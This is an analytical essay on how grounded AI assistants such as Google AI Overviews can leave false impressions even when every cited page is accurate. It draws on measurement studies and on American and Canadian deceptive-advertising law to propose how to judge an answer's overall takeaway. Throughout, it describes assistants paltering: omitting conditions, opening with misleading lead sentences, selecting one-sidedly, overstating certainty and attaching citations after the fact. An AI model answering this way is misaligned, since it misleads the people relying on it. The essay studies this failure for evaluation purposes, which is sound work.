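# Judging whether an AI assistant's answer misleads as a whole when its linked sources are accurate

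## How an answer can mislead when its sources are accurate

A grounded assistant is an AI system that answers questions from documents, such as web pages it has just looked up or files that a user or company has supplied, and usually links to them. Google AI Overviews, the generated text that appears above Google's ordinary search results, are probably the most widely read example. ChatGPT works in much the same way when it searches the web. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite Google's figure of more than two billion users worldwide for the Overviews. When they sent 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026, an Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

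An answer can leave its reader believing something false even when every page it links to is accurate. The fault can be hard to find because each sentence may be correct on its own.

### What the assistant does, and what its links promise

According to Google's guidance for website owners, its search system first finds relevant pages, then the model reviews the information in them and writes a response, which appears alongside clickable links. One question may lead to several searches. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model may also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. ChatGPT also rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send more after seeing the first results, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or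 grounding.

For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through Google and found that AI Overviews, when they appeared, averaged 83 words and cited about seven pages. A text that short has to leave out nearly everything in those pages, so whether an omission is a fault depends on what the reader needed.

Google says the links in its answers lead to pages that "support the information in the response". Anthropic promises "the exact passages that support each claim" in *Citations*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude models. The software splits a plain-text document into sentences and links each cited part of the answer to the sentences it is based on. OpenAI is more guarded, warning on its help page that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advising users to open a source and check that it supports the answer.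 All three companies address whether the sources support the answer, but none promises anything about what the reader will believe after reading it.

A claim is one checkable statement taken from an answer, though the answer may not state it in full. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the world's biggest penguin with a citation directly after the word "tallest". The cited statement is a single word, but the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A source supports a claim when someone who reads the source would accept that the claim follows from it. The takeaway is what a reader believes after reading the whole answer, including things that no sentence in it states.

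Wallat and colleagues also ask whether the model relied on the page it cites, or produced the answer without it and attached a fitting page afterwards. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were attached afterwards. A reader who opens such a page may still find the claim there, so this is a separate problem, though a serious one for anyone who wants to understand the system.

### Contradicting the page, and misleading in spite of it

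The simpler failure is an answer that contradicts the accurate page it links to. One Overview that Xu and colleagues collected described Artemis II, NASA's crewed 2026 mission, as orbiting the Moon. According to the cited material, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Of the 98,020 claims that the researchers extracted from Overviews, the cited pages supported 89%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another over 1.4%. For the remaining 7.0%, the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve, which excluded social media posts and paywalled passages.

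In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a much higher error rate for ten models with web search. The models distorted or invented what the page contained in 30.6% of 761,495 citations, with rates ranging from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages that an Overview cited, whereas Seo and colleagues compared each sentence only with the page linked to it. A sentence supported only by a neighboring link would therefore pass in Xu's study and fail in Seo's. The systems and the questions differed too. Whatever the rate for a given product, a reader can catch this kind of error by opening the linked page.

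An answer can convey something false even when its sources support every sentence, and checking each sentence against its source will not catch this. People often mislead each other in the same way. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from both making false statements and passively leaving out relevant information.

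An accurate answer can mislead through the inferences people ordinarily make in conversation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan concludes that she is not going. If Barb does have to work but knows that she will also be at the party, she may have misled Alan without saying anything false. Alan drew his conclusion from her words only because he assumed they answered his question and knew that going to a party is not work.

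*Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the concept of paltering to AI assistants and keeps intent in the definition. Its instructions to an evaluator describe statements that are technically true but "intentionally omit key context or details". Intent is hard to establish for an assistant, and the reader's false belief is the same either way. Yi's definition in *RCMN* (2026), a framework for analyzing public discourse, fits better because it doesn't depend on intent, which Yi records separately. Yi defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are true. One of Yi's cases is a social media post with accurate American poverty figures. The post encouraged readers to credit Donald Trump's policies with a fall in poverty and blame Joe Biden's for a rise, and it gave too little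 weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programs of those years. Yi's "likely reader interpretation" is close to a takeaway, but Yi infers it from the message, while a takeaway is what a reader actually ends up believing.

### Ways a supported answer misleads

At least six routes lead from supported sentences to a false takeaway. The illustrations are invented except where they name a source.

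- A missing condition. In an example from Competition Bureau Canada's *The general impression test*, a seller offers a "free trial" that locks customers into a monthly fee if they do not return the samples in time.
- A misleading lead sentence. A traveler asks whether she needs a visa, and the answer opens with the true statement that visitors from most countries do not. Hers is one of the exceptions.
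- A qualification placed too late. An answer calls a wild mushroom edible, spends three paragraphs on recipes, and only then adds that it is poisonous raw.
- An order of events that implies a false cause. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearrange a true story so that a woman's outing with another man seems to have set off her partner's violence. In the true order the violence came first.
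- One-sided selection. Five reviews of a phone divide three to two, and the answer reports only the points that the three favorable reviewers made.
- More certainty than the source has. *SemanticCite* (2025) gives the case of a source in which exercise lowers the risk of heart disease "by up to 50% in some studies", which a citing author turns into a guaranteed 50% reduction.

There is some direct evidence that leaving out a condition can mislead readers. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews, the headline and image people see before they open an article, with the full story. Omission was the main cause of misleading previews. The misleading headlines mostly stayed on the article's topic but shifted its perspective or implication, and adding the missing background or condition often prevented the wrong inference. Previews that misled about causes, timing or scale were harder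 to fix because the rewrite had to state a relation that the original had left implicit. News previews differ from an assistant's answers, but many people read either one without reading the longer text behind it.

Huang and colleagues measured one-sided selection in deployed systems, but not its effect on readers. They estimated how much of each cited page's content appeared in the answer. In Google's Overviews, that share was 13.8 percentage points lower for negatively worded pages than for the average cited page. They found no significant effect of this kind in an OpenAI model with web search. There can be good reasons for a summary to use less of a negatively worded page, so the figure shows uneven selection but doesn't establish that anyone formed a false belief.

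In the same study, Huang and colleagues conclude that search-based answers are less hedged than their sources warrant, but their evidence is indirect. They found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 60% less common in the Overviews than in answers from an OpenAI model without search. They didn't compare the hedging in the answers with the hedging in the cited pages, so it remains a plausible guess that the answers left out caution the pages contained.

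Overstated certainty can also count as either of the two failures, depending on how strictly one reads "support". A strict checker would reject "guarantees a 50% reduction" because the source doesn't support a guarantee, and the answer would then count as contradicting its page. Many checkers would accept "exercise can cut the risk by up to 50%", even though it omits "in some studies" and the warning that results vary.

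### The gym example

In an invented example, a gym states on its web page that members may cancel at any time and that requests go through an online form. The page also states that the gym refunds the joining fee only within 10 days of signing and never refunds monthly dues. A member who joined three months ago asks a grounded assistant about cancelling and getting money back. The assistant replies in three sentences that members may cancel at any time, that refunds are available and that members make requests online, with a link to the gym's page after each sentence.

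The page is accurate and, on an ordinary reading, supports each sentence, but the member will still come away expecting money. She will get none, because the 10 days ran out long ago and the dues were never refundable. The answer misleads her mainly because it leaves out a condition, but also because she asked about her own money. She therefore takes "refunds are available" as an answer about her money, just as Alan took Barb's remark about work as an answer about the party. The same three sentences would do much less harm to someone who signed up yesterday, since that person can still get the joining fee back. Judging the answer therefore requires considering the question and what the assistant knew about the person asking, as well as the answer and the page.

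Stricter checking of each sentence would catch some misleading answers, but not all of them. The claim that "refunds are available" was arguably never properly supported, but it would probably pass the test used by Xu and colleagues. They count a claim as consistent with its sources if the support is either literal or inferred, and the gym's page does allow a refund in one circumstance. *SemanticCite* would probably grade the claim "partially supported", its middle grade for claims that are right at the core but omit essential caveats. But if the assistant had quoted the 10-day condition word for word after several paragraphs on how to fill in the form, every sentence would pass the strictest check, and a member who stopped reading early would still miss the condition.

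Brevity isn't much of an excuse either. In one sentence linking to the same page, the assistant could have said that she can cancel at any time but that, three months in, the gym will refund neither her joining fee nor her dues.

The remaining defense of the original answer is that the correction was one click away. Advertisers have long made a similar argument about fine print, and consumer-protection law responds by judging an advertisement by its overall message. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, considers the "net impression" an advertisement conveys. In a 2016 Federal Register notice, it required any qualifying information to be prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome a misleading impression. Canadian courts must weigh a message's general impression together with its literal meaning, as Competition Bureau Canada explains.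 The question is whether these tests, developed for advertisements, can supply criteria for evaluating an assistant whose every sentence links to an accurate page.

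## What American cases say about headlines, fine print and links

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define "deceptive". The FTC (1983) drew a definition from decades of its own cases and set it out in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency and the courts have relied on the statement since.

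Under this definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning it would probably affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to show that an advertisement actually fooled anyone. Nor does it have to prove fraudulent intent, as Judge Edith Jones (2026) noted in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* when she compared the federal rule with the older law of fraud. The lack of an intent requirement makes the rule easier to apply to AI assistants, whose intent is hard to establish.

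### Express claims, implied claims and omissions

An advertisement states express claims outright, so their words establish their meaning, but readers have to infer implied claims. To find implied claims, the Commission considers the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other. The statement's examples include a Listerine label on which the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" came immediately before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. Nothing on the label connected the two, but the Commission found that placing them together implied that Listerine can cure, prevent or relieve colds because it kills germs.

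Commissioners often reach such findings through what lawyers call facial analysis, which means reading the advertisement and reasoning about it without asking any consumers. The Commission has sometimes found this insufficient. In one case its lawyers argued that shoppers in Alaska would take unmarked craft goods for the handmade work of Native Alaskans. The Commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had no evidence that shoppers assumed this, and looking at the goods could not settle it. In such cases the agency needs outside evidence like expert opinion, consumer testimony or copy tests, which are surveys of what people take an advertisement to convey.

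An omission is deceptive when the missing information would have corrected a belief that the rest of the advertisement encourages. In its policy statement on food advertising, the FTC gives the example of a cracker with 2 grams of fat that is advertised as having "one-third less fat than Brand X", which has 3. The claim is true, but readers may imagine a much bigger difference, so the advertiser may need to give the grams as well. Advertisers can still leave out helpful nutritional facts as long as the omission doesn't create a false impression, and a grounded assistant needs the same freedom to leave out useful details.

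### Reasonable readers and material beliefs

Advertisers aren't responsible for every misreading. In a 1963 decision that it quotes in the 1983 statement, the FTC concluded that American bakers could go on selling Danish pastry under that name even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, a term for which the statement gives no percentage. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

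The standard also depends on the audience. The Commission judges a cure advertised to terminally ill people by how it would affect an ordinary member of that group, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. An assistant often has better information about its audience than an advertiser does, because the person has typed a question and perhaps described her situation. In the gym example, the relevant reader is someone who joined three months ago.

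The materiality requirement excludes false beliefs that wouldn't matter to the reader's decision. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, and so are claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics. For other implied claims, it may need evidence, such as a survey or proof that people pay more for the advertised feature.

These presumptions don't all carry over to assistants. The presumption for express claims rests on a guess that a business wouldn't pay to promote something its customers don't care about. An assistant's answer may contain plenty of detail that nobody cares about, so a statement's presence there is weak evidence that it matters. The presumption for health, safety and cost carries over more easily, because it depends on what readers care about.

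### When accurate text corrects a headline

The line in the 1983 statement most relevant to linked sources is "accurate information in the text may not remedy a false headline". The reason given is that reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline. The words "may not" are important, because the statement's notes include decisions on both sides of the question.

Litton Industries advertised surveys of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that they covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The Commission held that this disclosure couldn't correct the headline's description of the people surveyed. But it accepted another fine-print qualification in the same campaign, "Litton and one other brand", because it had "only limited relevance". A qualification therefore has to be more prominent when it changes the message more.

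In D.L. Blair, a case about a contest, the headline was possibly misleading, but the text removed any false impression and nobody could enter without reading it. A federal appeals court also overruled the Commission's holding that no qualifying words could ever cure the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". So a correction can sometimes make up for a bad headline, provided that it reaches the reader.

In 2014 the FTC sent warning letters to more than 60 companies about their fine print. It then advised businesses to consider a disclosure's size, its wording, where it appears and how close it is to the claim it modifies. "What the headline giveth, the footnote cannot taketh away," it added. It declined to prescribe a font size because it considers a disclosure adequate if consumers "notice it, read it, and understand it". That standard applies to linked pages with little adjustment. A link would count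 as a disclosure to the extent that readers open the page, find the condition and understand it.

### Kraft and the calcium in five ounces of milk

In the 1980s Kraft advertised its cheese slices to parents worried about calcium. In one set of ads, a mother said that imitation slices use hardly any milk, while Kraft "has five ounces per slice", so her daughter gets the calcium that growing bones need.

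Kraft did use five ounces of milk in each slice, but processing removed roughly 30% of the calcium, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). An FTC administrative law judge found that a slice had about 70% of the calcium in five ounces of whole milk, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Halt False Claims, FTC Orders Kraft*. The accurate statement about milk falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. The comparison with imitation slices was misleading in a similar way, because most of them contained about as much calcium as Kraft's, whatever their milk content.

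Kraft later changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and added a small line giving the 70% figure. The line was accurate and directly relevant, but the administrative law judge found it inconspicuous and confusing, and held that it didn't stop the advertisements from misleading.

On appeal, Kraft argued that the Commission should need consumer evidence to find an implied claim. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, a holding summarized in the title of a law journal's note on the decision, *FTC Not Required to Rely on Extrinsic Evidence*. Kraft's objection still has some force, since commissioners are not typical shoppers and an advertiser may struggle to predict what they will read into a commercial. In this case the inference took little interpretation, because the commercial itself moved from milk to calcium to a child's bones. An evaluator who claims to see a subtle implication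 in a long answer about pensions has less support for that reading and more need to ask some readers what they understood.

Kraft also argued that the amount of missing calcium was too small to matter. The Commission based its finding of materiality partly on Kraft's own surveys, in which most respondents rated calcium as very important to their decision to buy. The court accepted that finding.

### Cyberspace.com and the $3.50 check

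Between 1999 and mid-2000, the companies in the Cyberspace.com case mailed 4.4 million offers of internet access to individuals and small businesses. *Misleading checks work*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2006), quotes the court's description. Each mailing included a check, usually for $3.50, with the recipient's phone number on it. The check was attached to a form that looked like an invoice, with columns for an invoice number, an account number and a "discount taken". The companies disclosed in small print on the back of the check that anyone who cashed it was agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet service, which they then added to the person's phone bill.

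The defendants argued that they were protected because the terms were printed on the back of the mailing. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, holding that a mailing may mislead through its net impression "even though the solicitation also contains truthful disclosures". As Tushnet summarizes it, the mailing gave the impression of an invoice that settled some small debt. The companies billed about 225,000 people and businesses, but fewer than 1% of them ever logged on, which suggests that most had not knowingly bought internet access.

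The defendants also wanted the court to require proof that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm. Under that rule, the agency would lose if people could have protected themselves by reading the back. The Ninth Circuit refused to add that requirement to the test for deception. The agency won more than $17 million in redress for consumers.

This is probably the closest American precedent on the argument that a reader could always have clicked the link. Opening a linked page takes at least as much effort as turning over a check. But the mailing was an extreme case, because its whole design suggested a routine payment. An answer that is merely too brief and has a prominent link beside it would be harder to condemn on the basis of this case alone.

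### Intuit and the word "free"

Intuit sells the tax software TurboTax and offers a free version to people with what it calls "simple tax returns", who make up about a third of American taxpayers. It ran commercials set at a cattle auction, an exercise class and a spelling bee, in which the characters said almost nothing but "free". Later versions ended with an announcer saying that "TurboTax Free Edition is free" and telling viewers to see the website for details. The announcer's statement was literally true, as Intuit argued in its defense.

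Alvaro Bedoya wrote the Federal Trade Commission's unanimous opinion in *In the Matter of Intuit Inc* in January 2024. He concluded that Intuit had told viewers in its advertisements that they could file their own taxes for free. That was false for roughly two-thirds of taxpayers. Intuit replied that it had also named a particular product, limited the offer to simple returns and pointed viewers to its website. Bedoya found each of these qualifications inadequate.

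The product name made little difference because viewers hardly noticed it. In Intuit's own research on earlier commercials, only about 5% of viewers came away with the name of the specific version. Names such as "Free Edition" also repeated the "free" message that they were supposed to limit.

The words "simple returns" often appeared in small, faint type for a few seconds at the end of a commercial. Bedoya found that they failed even when viewers could read them, because the ordinary meaning of "simple" differs from Intuit's. Someone with a salary and a mortgage may well think her tax return is simple, but the mortgage deduction would disqualify her. The agency's expert surveyed people who didn't qualify for the free version and hadn't recently used TurboTax, and 55% of them believed they had a simple return.

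The dispute over the website comes closest to the problem of linked sources. Intuit argued that nobody could use the product without visiting the site, where the full terms were available. According to Bedoya, visitors to the homepage saw the same claim again in large type, while the eligibility rules were behind a much smaller link labeled "simple tax returns" or "See why it's free". People who wrongly thought they knew what a simple return was had little reason to click through to the correct information.

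The same thing could easily happen with an assistant. A gym member who has read that refunds are available believes she has her answer, so she may not open the linked page, where she would learn otherwise.

Bedoya also relied on the first-contact rule, under which a seller breaks the law by attracting a customer through deception, even if the customer learns the truth before paying. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) illustrates it with encyclopedia salespeople who got into people's homes by posing as researchers. Intuit argued that the rule applied to physical shops but not online. Bedoya answered that a misleading advertisement takes up people's time and exposes them to more selling, whether or not they pay. The rule fits assistants less well, because an assistant usually isn't luring the reader to the linked page, and she often reads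 only the answer.

The Commission's order still let Intuit link to the terms of a free offer where advertising space was limited, according to MarketBeat's *TurboTax maker Intuit barred from advertising free tax services* (2024).

### What the court of appeals did with the Intuit order

On March 20, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the order and sent the case back to the agency. Jones wrote that deceptive-advertising claims closely resemble traditional lawsuits for fraud and deceit, so under SEC v. Jarkesy, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the agency had to bring them in federal court rather than before its own administrative judge. She also called the order "remarkably broad."

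The court didn't decide whether the advertisements were deceptive. It also left open Intuit's arguments that the evidence was insufficient, that the Commission had applied too strict a standard, and that the website should count in its favor. Jones warned that the Commission might face a higher standard of proof on the next attempt. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June, in *Intuit, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and noted that the Commission could still pursue such claims in federal court.

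Doxo, an online bill-payment service, agreed in August 2026 to pay the FTC $2.1 million over allegedly misleading advertisements and fees, after a federal judge had decided part of the case, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*.

Bedoya's opinion is therefore worth reading for its reasoning, but it isn't binding precedent. A federal court in California had already refused the agency a preliminary injunction against the same advertisements. During those proceedings, Judge Charles Breyer remarked that "nobody thinks it is free to everybody". Bedoya's reply seems right. People can know that an offer has limits without knowing that the limits exclude them.

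### The 2013 guidance on hyperlinks

The Federal Trade Commission's most specific advice on links is in *.com Disclosures*, a 2013 staff document. It allows advertisers to put some qualifying information behind a link if the link is easy to notice, sits close to the claim and leads directly to the information. It advises against using a link for a qualification that is inseparable from the claim, particularly one about cost, health or safety.

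The wording of the link matters too. In a passage that Bedoya quotes, the guidance says that labels such as "details", "more information" or "terms and conditions" are likely to be inadequate because they don't convey the "importance, nature, and relevance" of the linked text. By this standard, most citations in an assistant's answer would probably fail as disclosures, because a small number or the name of a website identifies the source of a statement but doesn't indicate that the page contains a condition that changes the answer. A link reading "refunds only within 10 days of joining" would do much better, but it would also put the condition in the answer itself.

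Staff asked the public in June 2022 how to revise the guidance. They had not replaced it by January 2024, when the Commission still cited the 2013 text in the Intuit case. The guidance is advice, not law, so a company can depart from it without automatically breaking any rule.

### DirecTV and the difficulty of judging thousands of advertisements

The agency doesn't always win these arguments. In 2015 it sued the satellite television company DirecTV, alleging that its advertisements didn't make clear that customers had to sign a two-year contract and that the price would rise in the second year. The agency sought nearly $4 billion for customers, arguing that some 40,000 advertisements were deceptive.

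In August 2018, after hearing the agency's evidence, Judge Haywood Gilliam ruled against it on most of the case. The advertisements varied in their wording, layout and disclosures, and the agency hadn't shown that they all left the same false impression. Intuit later relied on this decision. In response, Bedoya acknowledged Gilliam's finding that DirecTV's advertisements themselves disclosed the details adequately, so the first contact with customers wasn't deceptive. Both decisions can be right, because they concern different advertisements. But DirecTV shows that small print sometimes works, and that a court may want proof from an agency that says it didn't.

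Variety is a bigger problem with assistants than with advertising, because an assistant may word its answer differently each time someone asks, while an advertiser runs the same commercial thousands of times. An evaluator who shows that one answer about gym refunds is misleading hasn't yet shown anything about the assistant's other answers. To make a general claim about the product, the evaluator would need to judge each answer in a sample.

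### Front labels and back labels

Private lawsuits over food and cosmetics raise the similar question of whether a shopper must read the back of the package. The Ninth Circuit has answered it both ways in cases under California's consumer-protection laws.

In Williams v. Gerber (2008), parents sued over Gerber's "Fruit Juice Snacks" for toddlers. The package showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the only juice in the snacks was white grape, and the main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. The ingredient list disclosed this accurately. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. The judges wrote that reasonable shoppers shouldn't have to look beyond a misleading front to find the truth in small print on the side. Shoppers expect an ingredient list to add detail that confirms the front, and don't check it to find out whether the front misled them.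 Many readers probably see an assistant's citations the same way, as support for the answer rather than a possible correction to it.

By contrast, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company in McGinity v. Procter & Gamble (2023). The front of a Pantene shampoo bottle carried the words "Nature Fusion" and a picture of an avocado. Sean McGinity took this to mean that the shampoo was natural, but it contained many synthetic ingredients. The court thought the phrase was too vague to promise a natural product, since it could just as well mean a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients, and the back label resolved the ambiguity. The judges gave little weight to McGinity's survey of shoppers because the respondents hadn't seen the back label.

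The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in Moore v. Trader Joe's (2021), about a jar of "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey" that also contained honey from other flowers. The court reasoned that shoppers would know nobody can make bees visit only one kind of flower, and that the low price would also tell them the honey wasn't pure manuka. Context can include what readers already know, so the same answer from an assistant is more likely to mislead a beginner than an expert.

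These decisions fit awkwardly with the 1983 statement. When an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the Commission holds the seller liable for the false one, but in McGinity the ambiguity helped the seller. If judges could call any loosely worded front label ambiguous, companies would have a reason to be vague.

Two other decisions limit that risk. In Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark (2024), a case about baby wipes labeled "plant-based", the Ninth Circuit explained that a label is ambiguous only if reasonable consumers would need more information before concluding that it makes a particular claim. Having two possible meanings isn't enough. The Seventh Circuit was more skeptical of back labels in Bell v. Publix (2020), a case about grated cheese sold as "100%" Parmesan. Bedoya quotes the court's observation that what matters is "how consumers actually behave", and grocery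 shoppers often decide quickly.

### When a reader has to look further

Together, the cases support a fairly simple rule. Readers can be expected to look further when what they have read is plainly incomplete and the rest is close by and easy to understand, but not when the first message seems to give a complete answer. Fine print can still carry a minor qualification, as in Litton, and text that readers must go through before acting can correct a headline, as in D.L. Blair.

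Two of the earlier examples fall on different sides of this rule. The traveler who asks whether she needs a visa first reads that visitors from most countries don't. The word "most" should make her wonder about her own country, so listing the exceptions in the next sentence might be enough. A bare link to an embassy's website probably wouldn't be enough, since the assistant could have answered her question if it knew her nationality.

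The gym member has less reason to go on reading. "Refunds are available" reads like a yes to her question, and a reasonable person in her position wouldn't feel that she needed more information before believing it, although a defender of the answer could call it ambiguous because it doesn't say when refunds are available or to whom. Under Williams and Cyberspace.com, the accurate page behind the link wouldn't stop the answer from being misleading. The false belief is also material, because it concerns cost and could affect whether she cancels now or keeps using the gym.

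## What Canadian cases say about the general impression

Canadian legislators put into statute an equivalent of the net impression test that the FTC and US courts developed case by case. Section 52 of the federal Competition Act makes it a crime to promote a product by knowingly or recklessly making a claim that is false or misleading in a material respect. Section 74.01, the civil counterpart, applies even without knowledge or recklessness. In both kinds of case, the court must consider the general impression a claim conveys as well as its literal meaning (section 74.03 for civil cases).

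Section 218 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act contains nearly the same instruction. It applies to the Act's bans on making false or misleading claims and on failing to mention an important fact.

Parliament added the words "general impression" to federal law in 1976 to cover advertisements that were literally true but left a misleading impression, according to Newman (2013), in *Richard v Time*, an article about the leading Quebec case. The literal meaning still matters, partly because it limits what sellers can argue. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Richard v. Time Inc* (2012) that words have their ordinary sense, so a merchant can't rely on a "subtle, technical or convoluted meaning". Intuit's special definition of a "simple" tax return would probably fail for this reason.

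### The sweepstakes letter

In August 1999 Jean-Marc Richard, a French-speaking businessman in Quebec, received a letter in English titled "Official Sweepstakes Notification" from Time, the magazine publisher. Near the top, it said in bold capitals, "MR JEAN MARC RICHARD HAS WON A CASH PRIZE OF $833,337.00!" The first half of that sentence was just above, in smaller type. It began "If you have and return the Grand Prize winning entry in time" and ended "we will officially announce that". The full sentence only described what Time would announce if Richard turned out to hold the winning entry.

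Time used this construction throughout the letter. Conditional clauses in small print led into statements in bold type that Time could now pay Richard the money, or that a bank check was on its way to his street. A list of recent winners included his name, with a note that Time had authorized payment. Time also told him that he would forfeit everything if he didn't reply, and that he could qualify for another $100,000 if he replied within five days.

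The contest rules were in small print on the return envelope. A computer had already picked the winning number, and Time would draw another winner only if the holder of that number failed to reply. Each entrant's chance in that second draw would be 1 in 120 million. The letter itself didn't mention that a winning number already existed.

Richard read the letter twice and concluded that he had won. The next day he showed it to a vice-president of his company, a native English speaker, who agreed. He returned the reply coupon and took out a two-year subscription to Time magazine in the process. The magazines and a free camera came, but no check did. When he telephoned, a Time representative told him that he hadn't held the winning entry and that the sweepstakes director who had signed the letter didn't exist.

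Richard sued for the prize or damages of the same value. In the Quebec Superior Court, Judge Cohen found that Time had made no contract to pay him. But she thought the conditional wording that defeated his contract claim also showed that Time had designed the letter to mislead. She awarded Richard $1,000 for lost sleep and embarrassment, and $100,000 in punitive damages.

Her two findings are consistent, because a contract depends on what the words commit the writer to, and deception depends on what they lead the reader to believe. Checking only whether each sentence of an assistant's answer is accurate is closer to the contract analysis.

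The Quebec Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Judge Chamberland found the letter eye-catching but not misleading to a consumer "with an average level of intelligence, scepticism and curiosity". He read the bold sentences together with their conditions and concluded that a careful reader would recognize the letter as an invitation to enter a contest. He suspected that Richard had understood this from the start.

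### One complete reading

The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Richard on the main issue. Justices LeBel and Cromwell wrote that the test for an advertisement is the first impression someone has after reading the whole text once, and that the layout counts as well as the words. They rejected the appeal judges' method of taking the letter apart and reconnecting its pieces, which had replaced the general impression with "an opinion resulting from an analysis". They said that method suits a commercial contract, which the parties may read several times to catch every subtlety.

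Time argued that Richard had kept the letter for a long time and could have studied it before replying. The judges rejected this argument, but they accepted that a rushed or partial reading doesn't give the general impression. A court has to consider the whole advertisement, including any corrections it contains, without assuming that the reader rereads it to work out how its parts fit together.

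Xu and colleagues split Google's Overviews into claims and checked each against its sources, which is the kind of dissection the judges described. This is a good way to find unsupported claims, but it can't establish the general impression and may even make that impression harder to judge. An evaluator who has already studied the gym's refund policy will find it hard to read "refunds are available" as the member would.

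The judges also thought that the Court of Appeal was wrong to imagine a reader of average intelligence, skepticism and curiosity. They worried that a standard of average intelligence would lead courts to assess how clever the particular plaintiff was, so that a merchant could escape liability if the customer it misled happened to be bright. They objected to skepticism and curiosity because a skeptical or curious person asks questions and may make her own inquiries, and her beliefs then depend on those inquiries instead of the advertisement. The law is meant to let people trust the impression an advertisement gives them.

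This last argument applies to linked sources. A gym member who opens the refund page and finds the 10-day limit has corrected the answer through her own effort, but the answer is still just as misleading for someone who trusted it.

### What "credulous and inexperienced" means

The Supreme Court of Canada replaced the Court of Appeal's consumer with the one that Quebec courts had used before, who is "credulous and inexperienced". The court used "credulous" to mean prepared to trust merchants based on the general impression their advertisements convey, and "inexperienced" to mean not especially practiced at spotting falsehoods or subtleties in advertising. It compared this consumer with the "ordinary hurried purchaser" of Canadian trademark law, who takes ordinary care to notice what is plainly in front of her.

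The judges also wrote that the average consumer understands the literal meaning of words unless the layout makes them unintelligible. She should therefore notice and understand a clear, visible correction, and an evaluator who applied this standard couldn't fault an answer merely because someone might misread it.

To apply the test, the court first describes the general impression that the text is likely to give a credulous and inexperienced consumer, then decides whether that impression is true. For Time to win, such a consumer would have had to understand from one reading that Richard's number was probably not the winning one, and that if it wasn't, he had only a tiny chance in a second draw that might never take place. The judges found it hard to see how she could. She would more likely conclude that he had won and only needed to return the coupon.

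In Richard v. Time Inc., the Supreme Court of Canada held that Time's letter was "riddled with misleading representations" even if nothing in it was actually false. It also found that Time had failed to mention important facts, because some of the contest rules were not apparent on a first reading.

The conditions in the letter sat right beside the claims they qualified, closer than most fine print, but still didn't prevent the misleading impression, partly because of their wording. "If you have and return the Grand Prize winning entry" is clear only to a reader who knows how such contests operate, and someone who has just read that she won may well take it as a formality. An assistant that writes "subject to eligibility, refunds are available" would make a similar mistake, since the member has no reason to think she isn't eligible.

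The return envelope is the closest thing in the case to a linked page. It came in the same mailing as the letter, and Richard had to handle it to send his reply, but the rules printed on it didn't stop the letter from being misleading. A British Columbia tribunal later considered a chatbot's answer that contained a link, in Moffatt v. Air Canada.

The Supreme Court kept the $1,000 award and cut the punitive damages to $15,000. The judges considered the violation intentional and calculated, and noted that it could have affected many people, but the harm to Richard was limited. They found nothing unlawful in inventing a sweepstakes director, because readers could tell the letter came from Time.

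### Fine print on a faxed form

*Richard v. Time* interprets Quebec's law, but courts applying the federal Act have also found documents misleading despite accurate fine print. In the Yellow Page Marketing case, decided in Ontario in 2012, a group of companies faxed forms to Canadian businesses asking them to confirm or update their directory details. The forms looked as if they came from the established Yellow Pages directory. The court found them misleading even though the fine print said that anyone who signed and returned one was ordering a two-year paid listing in a different, online directory.

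The case closely resembles Cyberspace.com, the American case about checks that signed people up for internet service. In both, the document seemed to call for a routine response, so recipients had little reason to look for a new contract in the small print. The Canadian recipients were organizations, whose staff handle forms all the time, so the protection extends beyond naive shoppers.

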